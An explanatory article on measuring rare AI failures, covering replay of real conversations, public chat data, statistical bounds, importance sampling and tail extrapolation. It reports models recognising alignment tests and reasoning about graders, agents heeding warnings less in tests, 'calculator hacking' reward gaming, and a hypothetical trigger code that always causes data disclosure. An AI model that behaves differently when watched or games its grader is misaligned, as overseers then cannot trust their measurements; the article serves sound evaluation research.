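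The researchers also looked for metagaming, which means reasoning about how someone might be checking or grading the output. It occurred in 0.12% of real replies and 0.076% of simulated ones, but in 62% to 76% of replies in two groups of alignment tests. The AI model explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real replies and 0.007% of simulated ones. The real and simulated rates are close in practical terms. But the last two correspond to about 54 and 21 replies, a difference too large to be due to chance, so the replay still seems to change something about how the model reasons.

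The problem is harder for agents, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and other systems. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools' responses. It gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

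Drawing sessions at random doesn't make the simulated tool responses in them accurate. Williams and colleagues tested how realistic their simulations were on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, drawn at random from those for which the company had the complete state of the code. A third AI model, the judge, saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all the extra information. A perfect imitation would give 50%. The researchers had tuned the simulator over eight rounds against a judge they were also improving, so a new judge might still find differences.

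OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when the task is real, and that an environment that fools one generation of AI models may not fool the next. An OpenAI system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The close match for GPT-5.2 may therefore not hold for current AI models.

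### Agents in tests and at work

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make an AI model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. As noted in the first section, all six AI models in the study heeded warnings less often in tests than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

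A gap in this direction makes the models look less safe than they are in use. Adding a constant to the test scores can't fix this, because the right correction for one model could be 27 points off for another.

Hsu and Arnesen think mistaken beliefs about the test's purpose may explain the gap, since correct guesses were associated with higher success rates. The gap was also largest in the AI models that most often stated a wrong purpose. These associations alone are weak evidence, because the purpose may have been easiest to guess in the cases where the right action was most obvious.

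The researchers therefore also varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to the success rate. Telling them the correct purpose of the evaluation raised the rate substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered it. This is better evidence because the researchers controlled what the agents were told. It suggests that recognising a test affects success less than misunderstanding its purpose does.

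The tests don't establish how much of the gap between staged and real cases comes from wrong guesses about purpose. According to Infobae, the overall success rate in the tests was 46.1%, compared with 61.3% when the AI model identified the correct purpose. If wrong guesses caused that whole difference, correcting them would raise the overall rate by about 15 points, less than half of the largest gap. The rest could come from imperfect matching of staged and real cases. For example, a real session may contain a clearer warning, or less reason to ignore it. A random sample of real sessions would estimate the rate in use without matching, provided the grader could recognise the relevant decisions.

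### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

Nobody outside OpenAI can sample its private logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. WildChat's creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish what they wrote. The researchers drew 100,000 conversations at random and had three newer AI models rewrite the last reply in each. An outside evaluator who uses WildChat to draw conclusions about current use has to assume that volunteers from several years ago resemble today's users.

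*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that simulations using WildChat conversations had an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the simulations correctly predicted which of two AI models would misbehave less; guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original replies in WildChat.

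Some errors were much larger than the average. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis of five AI models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate of 1 or 100. For six behaviours involving tool use or longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains little of this kind of use. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Reweighting might help with ordinary chat, but it couldn't supply the missing agent sessions.

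Outside evaluators usually can't see an AI model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the misleading and related behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. Judgments of whether an AI model was hiding its uncertainty worsened most.

WildChat's main advantage is that anyone can give the same messages to AI models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 messages and 15 AI models from four developers, using GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the AI models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for creating test conversations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality more than serious misalignment, and they acknowledge that an OpenAI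 judge could favour OpenAI's AI models. The agreement supports using WildChat for rankings, but the forecasts could be checked against real failure rates only for OpenAI's AI models. An outsider who applied the method to another company's AI model wouldn't know whether the forecast's error was closer to 2 or 20.

Developers could publish these rates themselves. Williams and colleagues recommend including both the forecasts and the later comparisons in system cards, and they encourage other companies to test how well public conversations predict their own AI models' behaviour. OpenAI's October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), still has sections on challenging prompts and on cases flagged by users. Failure rates on such prompts can help compare AI models, but they can't be used to estimate how often the failures occur in use, because people selected the prompts after something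 had gone wrong or seemed to have gone wrong. The card also includes the test of respecting warnings. A month later, Hsu and Arnesen wrote that OpenAI was starting to track the gap between such tests and real use.

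## What can either approach say about rare failures?

A random sample of ordinary use often contains no cases of a rare failure, so the tester has to work out what they can conclude from finding none.

Suppose the airline worries that its assistant might show one passenger's booking to another. It draws 3,000 messages at random from its log, runs each once and finds no disclosures.

### No failures in n trials

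If disclosures occur at a rate F, the chance that n independently drawn messages all come back clean is (1 − F)ⁿ. The airline can take as its upper limit the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − F is close to −F when F is small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026), a preprint from a security company's research arm, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With no failures in 3,000 messages, the one-sided 95% limit is 0.1%. For n messages, the limit rises from about 3/n with no failures to about 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two.

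The probability comes from the random draw, so the limit holds whichever messages cause disclosures. But the airline receives about 400,000 messages a month, so a limit of 0.1% still allows for 400 disclosures. To bring the limit down to one a month, the airline would need 1.2 million random messages without a disclosure, three times as many as its log holds. By the same rule, a replay of 200,000 conversations with no failures, the size of most of OpenAI's replays, gives a limit of about 1.5 per 100,000.

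Repeating prompts doesn't get around this. Outputs from the same message aren't independent draws, so 3,000 clean outputs from 100 messages might only support a limit of 3/100, or 3%. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found a harmful response for 4 of the prompts. The report doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

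An automated grader's false alarms also matter more when failures are rare. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a true failure rate of one in a million will look about a hundred times higher. People can check the few flagged replies, but finding missed failures is much harder.

### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper limit doesn't tell the airline how strongly a clean result favours one rate over another. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares the chances of the same result under two hypotheses. If the failure rate is 0.1%, the chance that 520 random prompts are all clean is 59%. If the rate is half that, the chance is 77%. The ratio is

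(0.999/0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of about 44%, so finding no failures barely helps distinguish them. One failure would have given a ratio of 1.54 and raised that probability to 61%.

The table gives some of Kaur's figures for other rates. The last column shows how many clean prompts it takes to shift the odds tenfold towards a rate half as high.

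| Failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts are all clean | Clean prompts needed to exclude this rate at 95% | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The arithmetic is easy to check, and Kaur claims no new mathematics. I am less convinced by the argument that a clean result can outweigh a failure when failures are common. With 520 prompts, a clean result and a failure are equally strong evidence at a failure rate of about 0.13%, and Kaur emphasises that at 1% the clean result is 1.4 times as strong. But an AI model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average. A single failure is therefore also evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges later in the paper, so it doesn't conflict with a clean result.

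These calculations assume that the test prompts come from the population the claim is about. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate under another, because all the failures could occur on prompts that the test almost never includes but users send constantly. The figure of 520 is the size of AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that were not randomly sampled from real use. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user messages. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the users' messages. The benchmark prompts might still resemble real attacks, which this comparison didn't cover.

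A skilled attempt to make the AI model fail can provide much more evidence than a random prompt. Suppose a team would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe AI model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the team tries once and fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Kaur calculates that providing the same evidence would take about 4,400 random prompts without a failure when comparing a failure rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%. However, the 90% and 10% are invented, and real success rates would have to come from trials on AI models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. Even if the team writes a hundred messages, they count as one trial, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

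### The same limit for aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem with software that people's lives depend on. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. They treated the program as fixed and its inputs as random, so the chance of at least one failure follows the same formula as for an AI model.

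Software that only just meets the requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement would take about three times as long, with no failures during that time.

Some engineers hoped to avoid this with reliability growth models, which are statistical models that predict how the failure rate falls as programmers find and remove bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an experiment in which the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six bugs. For a system with ten inputs a second, the requirement was a failure probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input. According to the fitted line, reaching it would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000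 years of testing. The model therefore didn't make the testing feasible, even assuming that a line fitted to six points stayed accurate over another eleven orders of magnitude.

AI developers have one advantage, because they can run many copies of a model at once and don't have to wait for users to write. Butler and Finelli noted a similar exception for software that rarely receives input. In their example, the software receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, so the expected wait for a failure falls to 16 days. A developer could probably test for failures that occur once in a million replies, if grading is cheap. Testing for failures that occur once in a billion would take three billion replies without a failure.

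### Why no sample can rule out every failure

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but some prompts can still fail even when that rate is low. Suppose a frame contains a million prompts, exactly one of which causes a failure. A random sample of n prompts misses it with probability 1 − n/1,000,000, so even a sample of 100,000 misses it 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the tester has to run 950,000 of the million prompts.

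Testing the whole frame isn't enough either if the outputs vary. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 95% still produces a clean output one time in 20. If the tester runs every prompt once and every output is clean, the tester still can't rule out that one of the prompts usually fails.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) shows that checking only one output per request can miss rare failures. The study gave five open AI models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful output. After 10,000 random outputs per request, 74.0% of the requests had led to at least one harmful output. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

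Errors by the automated grader might have caused some of this increase. With 10,000 outputs per request, a grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would make 63% of completely safe requests look unsafe. But the lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's outputs. If it was similarly accurate for Llama-3.1-8B, most of the 74% was real.

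A Bayesian analyst can assign a probability to the claim that an AI model never fails, but the prior largely determines the answer. Suppose the analyst gives a 50% probability to "never" and 50% to a failure rate of 0.1%. After 3,000 prompts without a failure, the probability of "never" rises to about 95%. If the alternative is a failure rate of one in a million, the same evidence raises it only to 50.07%.

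### Drawing failure-prone cases more often

The airline can learn more about rare disclosures by testing more of the messages likely to cause them. Importance sampling draws cases from a distribution q instead of the target distribution w, and corrects for the difference by weighting each result:

F̂ = average over the draws of (wᵢ/qᵢ) × yᵢ

This is the same idea as Horvitz and Thompson's weighting for unequal chances of selection. The tester knows both probabilities, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every possible failure has some chance of being drawn under q.

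Suppose 1% of messages name another passenger. The assistant discloses a booking in response to one in 1,000 of these and never otherwise, so F is one in 100,000. A simple random sample of 10,000 messages would have about a 90% chance of containing no disclosures. If the airline instead draws half of its 10,000 messages from those that name another passenger, it can expect five disclosures. Each has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the expected estimate equals F. Its standard error is about 45% of F. A simple random sample would need about 500,000 messages to match that.

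The method can also produce a badly wrong estimate, as in the example where the graders read only 20 ordinary conversations. If half of the disclosures came from messages that don't name anyone, the airline would miss all of those in about 97.5% of samples. Its estimate would then typically be half the true rate, and the calculated standard error would not reveal the problem.

The airline found no failures among the 5,000 sampled messages that name nobody, so a cautious upper limit on the failure rate in that group is about 0.06%. The limit for the whole log is at least that high. A simple random sample of 10,000 messages with no failures would have given a limit of 0.03%. Importance sampling improved the estimate because the airline had a good idea of where disclosures happen, but it weakened the guarantee about the rest of the log.

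### Varying the prompts or the outputs

An early test on language models, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used very small models with one, two or four layers. Each model always gave its most likely next token, so its output for a given prompt was fixed and only the prompts varied. Wu and Hilton defined eight distributions of artificial prompts, such as random strings of English words, and estimated how often a prompt would lead to a particular token. They knew from about 4.3 billion random prompts that the true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

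Two importance-sampling methods searched for prompts that made the token more likely. Wu and Hilton compared them with activation extrapolation, a model-based approach that fits a distribution to the AI model's internal values and calculates how often those values would produce the token. The better of its two versions split the values into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and recombined them into billions of artificial cases. Importance sampling was more accurate than either version, and all the methods did better than simple random sampling.

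The scores probably overstate how well all of the methods would work in practice. Many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A tester who doesn't know any true probabilities couldn't make this adjustment.

Angell and colleagues instead held the prompt fixed and varied the output. They sampled outputs from a less safe variant of the AI model, then weighted each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant. The method requires access to the AI model's weights, and the ratios can vary enormously because small differences in token probabilities multiply. If the variant makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole output becomes about 17,000 times more likely.

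They chose a variant that kept this variation low, and their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary outputs while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 outputs. But they excluded requests with no failures among the 10,000 ordinary outputs, which are the requests where a tester most needs the method. For one request, they estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 outputs can't confirm.

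An accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the model's behavior on a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request for hateful content, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would produce such content was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

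To estimate the failure rate F, a tester could draw prompts at random and use importance sampling on each prompt's outputs. This has the same limitation as running each prompt many times. If most of F comes from one prompt in a million that nearly always fails, the tester still has to draw that prompt.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that finds no failures can still provide information about the risk of failure. Two prompts may both have produced safe outputs even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion. Jones and colleagues use these differences to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

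They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93 and a probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.37. The score can be any number, and every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so extrapolating the score can't give an impossible probability.

Next, they take the ten highest scores among m test prompts. The highest corresponds to the top 1/m of prompts, the second highest to the top 2/m, and so on. They fit a straight line,

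log(share of prompts with a score of at least ψ) = aψ + b

and find the score at which the share is 1/n. Converted back to a probability, this is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.1%, the highest is 1%, and the points between them lie on a line. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then raises the score by about 0.41.

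| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.72 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −0.31 | 26% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the probability of exceeding ψ is

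1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β))

For high scores this is almost exactly exp(−(ψ − μ)/β), so its logarithm is nearly a straight line in ψ. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel family to apply by analogy with how AI models improve during training. The analogy is a reason to try the method but doesn't prove that the tail has this shape.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information on each of 19 topics. They divided the requests into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for real use. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer instead of sampling many answers and grading them. They tested two versions of Claude and their base models, which had not been trained as assistants.

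The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The figure was 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. A log-normal fit, which uses all the scores and assumes they follow a bell curve, underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make an AI model look safer than it is.

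Some of the misses were probably very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. The probabilities were usually tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms, but the ratio matters to a developer who expects billions of requests.

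In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would elicit that information more than half the time. Another experiment varied the developer's instructions and asked multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit.

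Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen prompts, and they report that the predictions were accurate. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% for testing and 70% for checking the predictions. This was a fairly easy test because the second set was only about twice as large as the first, and almost every original request probably had rewordings in both.

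Pernice and Aranguri (*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, 2026) extrapolate over outputs instead of prompts. For a fixed prompt, they measure how often less safe variants of an AI model fail and extrapolate the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer outputs than ordinary sampling and did better than importance sampling. But they measured success by AUC, so the result doesn't show that the estimated probabilities were accurate. They acknowledge that the trend is an empirical regularity that may not hold elsewhere.

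All these forecasts combine a sample with a statistical model. If the test prompts are a random sample, the sampling supports estimates for roughly the worst 1 in m prompts. Beyond that, the forecast depends on the tail keeping its shape and on prompts in use coming from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues assume the same distribution throughout, but they note that adversaries may adapt their requests to the AI model and that users may find new uses for it. A line fitted to ten points also depends heavily on which prompts were in the test.

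### A failure with no near misses

Suppose one message in a million contains an unusual booking code that always makes the assistant disclose another passenger's details. On all other messages, the elicitation probability is tiny. A random sample of 1,000 messages will almost certainly miss the code, as it would have missed the wording from the travel forum.

The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.3%. This is about 3,000 times the true rate, but it is correct, and the airline can see that the limit still allows for many failures.

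Extrapolation gives a much more precise answer, but the answer is wrong. Suppose the tenth-highest elicitation probability in the sample is 1 in 100 million and the highest is 1 in 10 million. The fitted line predicts that the worst of a million messages will have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 50,000. But there is a 63% chance that a million messages will include the code, in which case the worst one will fail every time. The airline can't detect the error by checking the fit, because the ten highest scores would be the same if the code had no effect. Running each message more often wouldn't reveal it either, because that would only measure the same scores more accurately.

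Importance sampling over outputs doesn't help, because the airline hasn't drawn a message with the code. Importance sampling over prompts helps only if the new distribution makes the code more common, and a distribution based on known failures might make the code even rarer. A search that changes a message step by step gets no guidance if the failure probability doesn't rise until the whole code is present.

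A statistical model can sometimes estimate a probability when nobody can find an example. ARC, the research organisation behind Wu and Hilton's work, illustrates this in its post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* with an AI model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling would return zero. But we can treat the hash as a random number and estimate the probability of any given hash as 1 in 2²⁵⁶. ARC hopes that statistical models of an AI model's internal values will eventually do something similar for harmful behaviour. The hash estimate is credible because researchers have good reason to think that SHA-256 outputs look random, but the airline doesn't have a comparably reliable description of its assistant.

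If the log records booking codes, the airline can put messages with unusual codes in their own stratum and test many of them. A few dozen tests would be enough to reveal a code that always causes a disclosure, if that code is common within the stratum. The airline can do this only if it suspects in advance that booking codes matter.
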